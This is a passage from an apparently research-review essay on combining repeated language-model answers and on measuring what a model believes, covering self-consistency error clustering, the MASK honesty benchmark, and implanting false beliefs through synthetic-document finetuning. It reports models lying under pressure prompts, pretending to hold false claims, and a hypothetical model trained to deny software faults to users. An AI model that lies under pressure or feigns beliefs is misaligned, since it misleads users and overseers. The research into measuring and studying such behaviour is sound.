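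*Self-consistency* means sampling a model's answer to one prompt several times and returning the most common one. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and is right twice. Self-consistency returns the correct answer if the six wrong answers all differ, but returns a wrong answer if four of them are the same.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this clustering with the *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

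C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose four of the six wrong answers give one value and the other two give another. Of the 30 ordered pairs of wrong answers, 14 match (12 from the group of four and 2 from the group of two), so C is 0.47. C would be 0 if all six wrong answers were different and 1 if they were all the same.

Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training or size can't explain a change in the index between modes. Althoubi compared two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, along with four other models, on five benchmarks. Each model answered every problem eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers. The table gives the average index over problems with at least two wrong answers.

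| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. It also made the models more accurate, so the two modes contribute different sets of failed problems. But the index still rose in nine out of nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. (The tenth had only seven such problems.)

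GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has four options per question. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, two wrong answers to the same question would match a third of the time. The 8B model's wrong answers matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it.

All eight answers to a problem came from the same prompt, so they differ because of random sampling, not wording. A high index therefore shows that one prompt keeps producing the same wrong answer, but another wording might produce a different one.

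The clustering did not make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also left fewer problems for voting to correct. The Qwen3 models were right less than half the time on 36.9% of problems without reasoning and 13.6% with it. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers closed a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, whether or not the models reasoned.

Weighting votes by confidence could discount a repeated mistake if the model were less confident when it repeated one. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this, using signs of confidence such as the probability the model gave its answer or how often it hedged. Across eight model configurations and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In a fitted combination of six signals,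 a high answer probability from the 8B model counted in favor of an answer when the model answered without reasoning, but against it when the model used reasoning.

### A preference for one wrong answer

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much agreement on wrong answers follows from a stable preference for one answer to each question. They worked with *runs*, which are batches of answers to the same question, and used a simulation:

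1. Take a run whose most common answer is wrong, and set it aside.
2. In the other runs on that question, count how often the model was right and how often it gave each wrong answer.
3. Simulate new runs by drawing votes independently at those rates, and keep the runs whose most common answer is wrong.
4. Divide the average share of votes for the winning answer in the simulated runs by the average share in the real ones.

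A result of 1 means that independent votes with a fixed preference reproduce all of the agreement.

The most common answer from GPT-4.1, now an old model, was wrong in 234 of 450 runs on GPQA-Diamond. The published figures imply that this wrong answer received about 87% of the votes on average. It would have received less than 40% if wrong votes had been spread evenly across the wrong options. A simulation that uses the model's stable preferences among the answers to each question gives about 79%. Across three sizes of GPT-4.1, these preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

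For five open-weight models, stable preferences reproduced all of the agreement on both benchmarks. We should expect this, because Zhang and colleagues asked each question 128 times with one fixed prompt, so the answers are separate draws from one distribution. Only a preference built into that distribution could make them agree.

The GPT-4.1 answers came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts. If wording shifts the preferred answer, votes within a run will agree more than one would predict from other runs, which could explain the shortfall in agreement. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between runs, the simulation more than made up the shortfall on AIME. They can't tell whether GPT-4.1 itself differs from the open-weight models, because the two datasets were also collected differently.

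GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer often changed between runs on the same question. It differed in 40% of pairs of runs on GPQA-Diamond and 82% on AIME. On GPQA-Diamond it changed 17% of the time even when at least 98% of the votes agreed, so near-unanimity in one run doesn't guarantee the same answer in the next. The records don't show what differed between the runs.

### From a stable answer to a belief

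A model can repeat a false answer even when its credence in that answer is below 0.5. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.28 in one of four options and 0.24 in each of the others. At temperature zero, it could choose the 0.28 option every time. The votes would be unanimous, even though the model's credence that the answer is wrong would be 0.72.

The preference may also have nothing to do with the content of the options. A model that tends to choose option C will do so consistently, regardless of what that option says. Althoubi describes an audit by Kaihua Ding in which shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement must have depended on position.

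More direct evidence comes from research on early stopping, which saves computing time by cutting off a model's reasoning once its answer appears settled. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, recorded complete chains of reasoning, then made the model give a final answer from many points along each one. In one problem, the model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row, but reached the correct answer, 46, when it was free to continue.

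Two annotators examined all 134 cases in which one model agreed with itself on a wrong answer to problems from MATH500:

| What the annotators found | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning had settled on a wrong answer | 33 | 24.6% |
| The reasoning had not yet converged | 76 | 56.7% |
| The answer was an artifact of the format | 25 | 18.7% |

In the unconverged cases, the repeated answer was an intermediate result, a placeholder or a guess that the model gave before it had a candidate final answer. The format artifacts included option letters given for questions without options.

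Mo and colleagues also asked for the answer at each point using two different wordings. They reason that a settled but mistaken belief should produce the same wrong answer under both. The two wordings got different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third.

Requiring longer agreement reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the rule required twelve matching answers in a row, 10.6% of stops (216) were on an answer that the model later abandoned. In 155 of those 216, the model replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

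These percentages don't carry over to prompt ensembles. The repeated answers came from successive points in one chain of reasoning, so each was based on mostly the same reasoning as the one before. The 134 cases also come from a single model with a tight limit on the length of its reasoning, which makes unfinished answers more common. Among completed answers, a larger share would presumably be settled. But in prompt ensembles too, a run of identical wrong answers looks the same whether the model has settled on the answer or is still working on it.

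It can also be unclear which of a model's stable answers should count as its own. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B was right less than half the time on 47.0% of questions without reasoning and on 33.9% with it. So on at least 13% of questions, reasoning took the model from mostly wrong answers to being right at least half the time. Which set of answers to use depends on whether one wants the model's immediate response or its considered view.

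Agreement on wrong answers is therefore much stronger evidence against independence given Y than for a belief. An index of 0.77 on four-option questions would be very surprising if votes were independent given Y and mistakes were spread evenly. A false belief would explain it, but so would a bias toward one answer position, a weak best guess or an ambiguous question.

### Nine models and no single believer

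A hidden variable estimated from several different models can't be the credence of any one of them. Rozza and colleagues, for example, pool nine small models with at most three billion parameters each. Their label model assumes that each of the nine gives the true answer with its own fixed probability π and otherwise picks at random among the m other answers the group produced. Each model's vote then has the weight ln(πm/(1 − π)), which is the weight from the worked example when there are only two answers. They use expectation-maximization to estimate every π from the unlabeled answers.

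With weights fitted from agreement alone, the group scored 76.9%, 2.0 points above its best member. When Rozza and colleagues set the weights from labeled questions instead, the group scored 76.2%. The difference is too small to show that either approach is better.

Weighting mattered a lot because the models varied so much in quality. A plain majority vote scored 63.0%, twelve points below the best model. Sampling eight answers from each model and weighting the models equally raised the score to 71.4%, and fitted weights added another 5.5 points. Most of the group's advantage over the best model came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where it was 20 points ahead. On two multiple-choice benchmarks that made up three quarters of the questions, the group and the best model scored almost the same.

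So a label model can raise accuracy even when there is no shared opinion to estimate. If the same equations raise accuracy when applied to answers from several prompts to one model, the gain alone is no reason to think they estimate the model's belief.

The hidden variable might be a kind of received opinion, since the nine models learned from overlapping text. Two results give this some support. When two of the models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. The label model was also badly overconfident, giving its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1% when only 76.9% of them were right. But received opinion is a pattern across many models, and no single model's credence has to match it.

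Rozza and colleagues tried to represent the shared mistakes with a second hidden variable, a *lure*, which is a wrong answer that several models tend to give. With sampled answers, adding the lure lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points, depending on which models they allowed to share one.

They also found that the parameters that fit the votes best can give very inaccurate answers. With one answer per model, every version of the data had a solution that fit the votes better than the reported one but was right only about 9% of the time. It gave the strongest models the lowest reliabilities and counted their votes as evidence against the answers they chose. Starting the algorithm with every reliability at 0.6 avoided this solution, while starting at 0.3 led to it every time. Starting at 0.6 therefore amounted to assuming that the models were reasonably reliable.

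### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A majority vote among stronger models was less accurate than the best single model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

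The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, so aggregating their answers still gained almost 10 points. If each model had been right 74.6% of the time on every question, with independent errors, the majority would have been right on about 98% of questions. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

That is at least as much agreement as Althoubi found among repeated answers from a single model on four-option questions, although the two studies may measure agreement slightly differently. Wrong answers can therefore agree without coming from a single model. Each of the 15 models could separately hold the same false belief, perhaps learned from the same sources.

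Some questions also made shared mistakes more likely. Two of the ten hardest referred to a specific government resolution that the prompt did not include. For another two, the correct option was "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to choose a specific option instead. One question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A model that chooses a wrong option because it hasn't seen the relevant document may have no belief about it.

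Manrique and colleagues conclude that no way of combining answers without labels can recover the models' collective knowledge, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But they tested only a plain majority vote. For the nine small models, fitted weights alone raised the vote's score by about nine points, although beating the best model also required sampled answers. A weighted vote might also do better on Colombian law, but weights can't help much on questions where the strong models make the same mistake as the weak ones.

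The strongest models often make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two responses was better. The judges averaged 92% accuracy, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is that correlation, three such judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, while three independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 98% of the time.

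Different models can still correct one another when their wrong answers differ. Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, took twelve solutions to each problem from one large Qwen3 model and chose among them in two ways, by majority vote among the twelve and by using the answer most common among four models from different companies. On 674 olympiad problems, the majority vote scored 65.4% and the four-model method scored 72.6%. On GPQA, they scored 33.3% and 35.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

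Ning Liu also calculated how often a panel will be unanimous and wrong, which no measure of agreement can detect. Let M be the number of models and s the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. The rate is

sᴹ × (chance that all M models are wrong).

The second factor depends on both accuracy and the correlation between errors. If four models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 2.6%. If the correlation is 0.3, Liu's model of question difficulty gives 11.6%. With s = 0.8, the same increase in correlation raises the rate of unanimous mistakes from 1.0% to 4.7%.

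For the actual panel, this rate was zero on 60 AIME problems, 4.0% on olympiad problems, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. The highest rate is for a multiple-choice test, where there are few possible wrong answers. This may partly explain why the nine small models gained so much on arithmetic and so little on multiple choice, though their best member was also weak at arithmetic.

### A second hidden variable for shared bias

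If several language models judge the quality of a text, they may all give higher scores to long answers or confident prose. A label model with one hidden variable could then confuse this shared bias with quality. *CARE* adds hidden variables, called *confounders*, to account for such biases. Each judge's score can depend on the true quality Q and on one or more confounders C, and can also be directly linked to the scores of particular other judges.

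The first step resembles the search for dependent prompts in *Ask Me Anything*, which separates direct links between prompts from the effect of a single hidden variable. CARE allows for several hidden variables, each with its own pattern of how strongly it affects each judge's scores.

We can't tell from the scores which of these patterns is quality, because the fitted model would predict the same scores if we swapped the names "quality" and "length" throughout. CARE therefore assumes that quality causes the strongest variation shared across judges, and takes the strongest pattern to be Q. This could go wrong if, for example, length strongly affected half the judges' scores and quality only weakly affected all the judges' scores.

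*CARE* suggests two alternatives for such cases. One is to choose the pattern that affects all the judges most evenly, which assumes that a bias is usually concentrated in some of them. The other is to compare the patterns with a small set of human ratings, a form of external calibration.

To separate the patterns, the proof for continuous scores also assumes that the hidden variables are independent, differ in strength, and affect the judges in *orthogonal* ways, meaning that the dot product of any two variables' lists of effects is zero. If every judge gives length exactly half as much weight as quality, each score depends on Q + C/2, and the two variables merge into a single pattern in which length looks like part of quality. The method can therefore find a bias only if its weight relative to quality varies between judges.

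For yes/no labels and preferences, a second version, CARE-Tensor, divides the judges into three groups that are roughly independent given the hidden variables. It uses the associations among all three groups to estimate the average scores for each combination of Q and C. It, too, uses the strongest pattern to determine which combinations count as high quality.

*CARE* tests both versions with 11 to 20 models as judges. The table gives the percentage of judgments that match the human labels. For CivilComments, the judges decide whether a comment is toxic. For the other datasets, they decide which of two texts people preferred or rated as safer.

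| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six datasets. CARE-SVD, the version designed for continuous scores, did worse than the majority vote on three of them, although it had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. The Dawid–Skene model's independence assumption can lower accuracy, and the model scored about 15 points below a plain majority vote on the two PKU datasets.

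A more direct test of whether the method separates bias from quality is to change only the bias. In one experiment, the judges scored responses on a scale of 1 to 10 before and after someone added a fake citation, which left the substance unchanged. The judges' average score moved by 0.33 points and CARE's estimate moved by 0.23, so the method removed some of the citation's effect, but most of it remained.

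The confounders are also hard to identify. On a set of peer reviews, the first confounder had a 0.49 correlation with review length, so it plausibly reflects a preference for longer reviews. On PKU-SAFER, the strongest correlation with any measured feature was only 0.12.

This approach helps little when the prompts all go to one model. In the worked example, every prompt departs from the truth through the same B, and once B is fixed the votes are independent. The scores would therefore share only one pattern, leaving nothing to attribute to a confounder. CARE would label that pattern "quality", even though it would include the model's mistaken opinions.

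## Prompts used to establish what a model believes

The methods so far mostly combined answers to get closer to the truth, and what the model believes (B) came up as a rival explanation of why the answers agreed. Research on honesty has to estimate B deliberately, because the true label can't show whether a model lied. The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., March 2025) combines several prompts to estimate B and uses the true label only for a separate accuracy score.

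### Neutral questions and a question under pressure

MASK has about 1,500 examples. Each concerns a *proposition* that someone can look up, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020, or what the rate was. Each also has a *pressure prompt*, which gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. It might ask for a press statement, for instance, on behalf of someone whom the truth would embarrass. The test then has four steps:

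1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement, S.
2. Ask a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes/no one, add two indirect questions about related details.
3. Have another language model, the *judge*, extract the answer from each reply. A reply such as "some people say so" counts as no answer.
4. If the neutral answers agree, take that answer as B. If they conflict, or the model doesn't know, record "no belief".

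Honesty then depends on whether S matches B, and accuracy on whether B matches the true answer. For the earlier example of a travel brochure about seeing the Great Wall from the Moon, the possible verdicts include these:

| Neutral answers | Brochure | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "visible" | Visible | Inaccurate | Honest |
| All "visible" | Not visible | Inaccurate | Lie |
| All "not visible" | Visible | Accurate | Lie |
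| Mixed | Visible | No belief | Not counted as a lie |

The first row is a consistent mistake stated in good faith, while the second is a lie even though the statement is true.

The comparison only works if the pressure prompt changes what the model writes without changing what it believes. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that cite new evidence. Such evidence might reasonably change the model's belief while it writes the brochure, and the neutral questions, which don't mention the evidence, would then measure a different belief.

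One of the six types of example has no neutral questions, because the pressure prompt supplies the relevant fact. This may be why *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), which uses MASK to test fine-tuned models, describes honesty as consistency with the model's belief "or the ground truth". For the other types, if matching either one were enough, the second row of the table would count as an honest answer instead of a lie.

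### Unanimity instead of a majority

A majority vote among five yes/no answers always assigns the model a belief, while the MASK rule assigns one only if all five agree. This makes a large difference for a model that is guessing. If the model flips a coin for every reply, its statement under pressure will contradict the majority answer half the time, so a majority vote would count it as lying on half the propositions. All five neutral answers would agree on only 6% of propositions, so under the MASK rule it would be counted as lying on only 3%.

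The unanimity rule misses many real leanings. In the worked example, each prompt returned B with probability 0.9. Five such answers all agree only 59% of the time, so the verdict would be "no belief" on 41% of questions, even though the model leans the same way on every one. A majority of five would have found B 99.1% of the time. Someone who wants to accuse a model of lying still has good reason to accept these misses, because fewer than one in 50,000 unanimous results would be for an answer other than B.

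Three of the five answers come from repeating a neutral question, so they test whether the answer stays the same across random samples more than whether it stays the same when the question is reworded. When the answer is a number, there are no indirect questions, and repetition is the only check. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's answers can be nearly unanimous in one run and different in the next.

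The rule for S is also much looser than the rule for B. Ren and colleagues' main score uses a single statement made under pressure. When they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, GPT-4o's rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. The estimated lying rate therefore depends on the rules for combining both the pressured statements and the neutral answers.

### Accuracy and honesty by model

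Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models, all now old. The table gives percentages of examples for five of these models. In the examples that are neither honest nor lies, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

| Model | Accurate | Honest | Lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6 | 27.5 | 21.5 |
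| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 |

GPT-4o was more than twice as accurate as Llama 2 7B and lied about twice as often. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty (100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other). A benchmark that scored statements against the truth would have mixed these two trends.

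The negative correlation between honesty and compute is partly due to the "no belief" verdict. The honesty score in that comparison is the share of examples without a lie, so a model gets credit for every proposition on which it has no consistent view. Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9, the best in the full results, although it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of cases. When Ren and colleagues left out examples without a belief, the correlation was still negative but weaker. With ten runs per pressure prompt, it disappeared. The results are good evidence that larger models were not more honest, but weaker evidence that they were less honest.

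Even some of the lies recorded for the smallest models are doubtful. Llama 3.2 1B was honest and dishonest almost equally often, as was the smallest Qwen2.5 model (15.9% honest, 15.4% dishonest). On a yes/no proposition, a statement unrelated to B would match it about half the time, so these models may have contradicted themselves by accident more often than they lied.

### What the neutral questions can't detect

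Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that this answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. Checking for consistency can therefore show that a model has no belief in this sense, but it can't show that a consistent answer isn't a belief.

This matters if all the neutral questions share a bias. Suppose a developer has trained a model to tell every user that the company's software has no known faults, but the model avoids those faults whenever it writes code. All the neutral answers would be "no faults". MASK would record this as the model's belief and count the model as honest when it repeated the claim in an advertisement. Adding neutral questions would only make this result look more reliable. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the neutral questions, and each comes after the same general instruction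 to be a helpful assistant. If that role changes the answers, it could change all of them in the same direction.

A yes-or-no B also omits how strong the belief is. In the earlier example where a model had a credence of 0.6 and wording had little influence, 98% of prompts returned "yes". The answers to five such prompts would all agree about 90% of the time, so the model's weak leaning would usually pass as a firm belief.

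The published checks mostly concern other parts of the procedure. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and the automated verdicts agreed with theirs in 86.4% of cases. This shows that the automated judge usually interprets replies correctly, but not that the replies express beliefs. In a more relevant check, GPT-4o was taken out of its assigned role and asked a follow-up question about its previous statement. Its admissions and denials of lying agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. But the follow-up question also applied no pressure, so it could share the neutral questions' bias.

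GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the true labels, and a person searched the web only if the two disagreed. The lead authors later reviewed nearly every example, but models from different companies often share mistakes, so a misconception common to both models could still have ended up in the labels. GPT-4o would then be scored as accurate for repeating it. When there are neutral questions, the error would not affect the honesty score, which doesn't use the true labels in that case.

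### Later criticism and newer scores

Checking a single proposition can miss most of what is dishonest in a reply. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares MASK's verdicts with those of a judge that reads the whole conversation, including the instructions that the user can't see. The two often disagreed. The judge found lies in many conversations that MASK labeled honest, and the researchers frequently agreed with the judge when they read the conversations. They think the problem is less serious when MASK is used to compare how prone different models are to lying, its main purpose, than when it is used to determine whether a particular reply was a lie.

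Scale AI, which built MASK with the Center for AI Safety, states that people wrote the pressure prompts adversarially against seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. Those models could therefore look worse than others that are just as willing to lie. MASK's lying rates also don't measure how often a model lies in ordinary use, because people designed the prompts to produce lies.

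Newer scores are hard to compare because "honesty" in this literature can mean either making honest statements or not lying. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, added a signal for honesty to the internal activity of seven open models as they wrote. Six of the models scored higher than they did with no signal or with a signal at only one layer, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20.8 to 38.0. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a similar technique and reports that Llama 3.3 70B rose from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. In Ren and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B was explicitly honest in 18.8% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B avoided lying in 55.1%. These figures are close to the two studies' starting scores, so the first study probably counted honest statements and the second probably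 counted cases without lies.

The correlation between MASK honesty and compute may also not hold for more recent models. In an exploratory comparison of 12 models that process both images and text, *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports high MASK honesty for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The correlation comes from models of early 2025 and before, so extending it to current ones would require new data.

### Models trained to accept a false claim

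In MASK, researchers have to find where B differs from Y. Researchers can instead create the difference. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) begin with a description of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that bakers set the oven to 450°F for cakes instead of 350°F. A language model turns this description into about 40,000 documents written as if the claim were true, and the researchers continue training another model on them as they would on ordinary web text. If the second model comes to believe the claim, B is 450°F and Y is still 350°F.

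Like Ren and colleagues, Wang and colleagues equate belief with consistent behavior, but they look for it in a wider range of situations. Some of their questions are multiple choice, with or without the true answer among the options, and others are open questions about the topic. In the most demanding test, they describe both the true and the false version and ask the model to reason about which is right.

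These tests can disagree about one claim. After training on documents about a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem. When shown both versions side by side, it identified the inverse cube law as false. A majority vote would therefore depend on the mix of prompts, returning "cube" if most were physics problems and "square" if most were comparisons. MASK's rule would return "no belief", which seems closer to the truth, but Schwitzgebel's "in-between" belief describes the case better than either.

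Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to measure how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared training on documents with two cheaper methods, which were to state the claim in the prompt or to edit the model's weights directly. For the claim about cakes, their questions included:

- direct questions about baking temperature;
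- indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, since hotter ovens wear out sooner;
- adversarial challenges, such as telling the model that its recent training included something false, or having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

Stating the claim in the prompt was enough to make the model use it in most indirect tasks. When challenged, these prompted models often abandoned the claim, whereas models trained on documents usually defended it unless it contradicted basic knowledge, as the inverse cube law does. Longer reasoning made little difference. Given up to 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) to reason, a trained Qwen3 32B model changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases for any kind of claim.

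These results show a weakness in any test of belief that uses only neutral questions. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model scored well on open and multiple-choice questions, so a test made up of five neutral questions would have classed its pretence as belief. The pretence became apparent only when they also told the model to scrutinize its reasoning.

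Training on documents might also produce something like pretence. The documents in *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* say that Qwen3 believes a claim and that the claim is false. After training on them, Qwen3 32B acted to a moderate extent as if the claim were true, but much less so when doing so would harm the user. If it had simply learned what the documents say, it would have learned that the claim was false, so some of Qwen3's behavior seems to come from playing the character they describe.

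### Evidence from inside the model

Behavior can't settle whether a model believes a claim or is pretending, so Slocum and colleagues also looked at the model's internal activity. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier of this activity, to separate true statements from false ones on ordinary facts, and then applied it to the implanted claims. The probe usually classed a claim as true after document training, but also when the claim was only in the prompt. The prompted models abandoned their claims when challenged, so a "true" classification from such a probe isn't sufficient evidence of belief.

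A harder test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on all but one of the topics and tested them on the one left out. When the claims were implanted by training on synthetic documents, the probes still identified most of the false ones. They failed on all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five dated before. These were the most plausible claims. Even a successful probe might be detecting something other than disbelief, such as the synthetic documents' tendency to describe facts as surprising.

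### How often the prompts recover the claim

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by a label stating its fact. They then put a new fact in the label and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. Their *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the label. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

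Their wider tests use 25 facts with 22 indirect questions each. If the label states that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, one question asks for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital and another asks for an estimate of its elevation. An adversarial question mentions in passing that New York is on the Atlantic coast and asks about ferries. On some of the indirect questions, the trained model did almost as well as one trained on a single fact, but it did worse when challenged.

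Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the label. The belief rate rose on most tests, but they warn that the model may just have learned not to mention the label. This is a risk whenever consistency is both the training goal and the evidence for belief. As a separate check, they decoded the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact in the label, and rare after training.

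### What a vote would recover

Wang and colleagues, Slocum and colleagues, and Sutradhar and Roger don't report fitting a label model to the answers they collected, or comparing the accuracy of a majority vote with a single prompt's. Sutradhar and Roger averaged over all facts and questions, which measures how often a response follows the implanted fact but not whether the answers about each fact agree. What follows is therefore a prediction.

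The table shows what a majority vote of five responses would produce at three of the measured rates. It assumes that each response follows the false fact with the same probability, independently of the others, and that every other response gives the true answer. The first two rows come from a smaller experiment and count every response that acted on the false fact, including those that cited the label.

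| Model | One response follows the false fact | Majority of five follows it | Accuracy of one response | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 16% | 70% | 84% |
| Trained on 40 facts | 57% | 63% | 43% | 37% |
| Trained on 10,000 facts | 86% | 98% | 14% | 2% |

Voting would remove nearly half of the original model's lapses into the false fact and raise its accuracy. After training on 10,000 facts, the same vote would remove most of the model's lapses into the truth. Adding prompts would then recover B better but lower accuracy, as the gain formula in the worked example implies for questions the model gets wrong.

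A label model would make the same mistake with high confidence. If half the questions were phrased so that the false answer was "yes", the three-voter formula would estimate the accuracy of each prompt in the last row at 86% instead of the real 14%, because it assumes that voters are more accurate than chance. After three identical votes for the false answer, the label model would give that answer a probability of 99.6%, which would be about right for B.

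Real data would probably show a smaller effect, because voting can help or hurt only if the model's answers about the same fact vary. An average of 57% could mean that the model always follows 57% of the facts and never follows the rest. Sutradhar and Roger's judge already sorts each reply by whether it fits the false world or the true one, so their records should contain the votes needed to check this.

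An experimenter could also choose how often B is right. Slocum and colleagues' smaller model, for example, was given equal numbers of true and false claims. If prompts returned B 86% of the time, a majority of five would return it 98% of the time. Voting would then raise accuracy by about 12 points if only true claims were implanted, lower it by 12 points if only false claims were, and have no effect with equal numbers of each. True claims would probably hold more firmly than false ones, so each kind would need its own rate. If voting were more accurate than those rates predict, that would be evidence that the prompts still carried some information about the truth beyond what the model had come to accept.

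## Estimating a degree of belief from sixteen responses

MASK and most tests of implanted claims show whether a model accepts a claim, but not how strongly the model believes it. Smolin and Wilder estimate that strength with much the same statistics as a label model, but their hidden variable is the model's degree of belief instead of the true label.

Smolin and Wilder start from *interpretationism*, a view in the philosophy of mind. In the version they quote, from Goldstein and Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder don't say whether this is what belief really is, but it gives them something to test.

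### A hidden belief instead of a hidden label

One of their cases is a 70-year-old man with no history of hypertension, diabetes or cardiovascular disease, who may have chronic kidney disease. Let z, a number between 0 and 1, be the model's degree of belief that he has it. Every response about this patient depends on z, plus random variation. For a yes/no decision, such as whether to screen him, the chance of a "yes" follows

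logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(z) is the log-odds, ln(z/(1 − z)). Each decision prompt has its own α and β. The chance of "yes" reaches one half at logit(z) = −α/β, and a larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. Because β is positive, a stronger belief in the disease always makes screening more likely. Without restrictions like these, the theory would have no content, since the digits of a single number could in principle encode any set of responses.

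When a prompt asks for a probability, the model's answer follows a beta distribution with mean z. These answers fix the scale of z. Decisions alone couldn't, because we could stretch or shift the log-odds of every z and compensate by changing the α's and β's.

For example, suppose that z is 0.15, β is 4, and the model switches from "no" to "yes" exactly where the instructions tell it to:

| Instruction: screen if the probability is at least | Equivalent bet | Chance of "yes" |
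|---|---|---|
| 5% | win 19 points or lose 1 | 99% |
| 10% | win 9 or lose 1 | 86% |
| 20% | win 4 or lose 1 | 20% |
| 33.3% | win 2 or lose 1 | 2% |

If the model says "yes" to the first two and "no" to the others, z is probably between 10% and 20%. Five differently worded questions about whether the man has the disease would probably all get a "no", which would only suggest that z is below one half. Extra votes push a label model's posterior toward 0 or 1, whereas more responses here make the estimate of z more precise without pushing z toward either extreme.

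Smolin and Wilder choose the parameters that make the observed responses most probable, averaging over the possible values of z for each case. The fit does not use true outcomes, so a model could be wrong about every patient and still fit perfectly, as long as its responses about each patient reflected the same mistaken belief.

### Predicting the withheld responses

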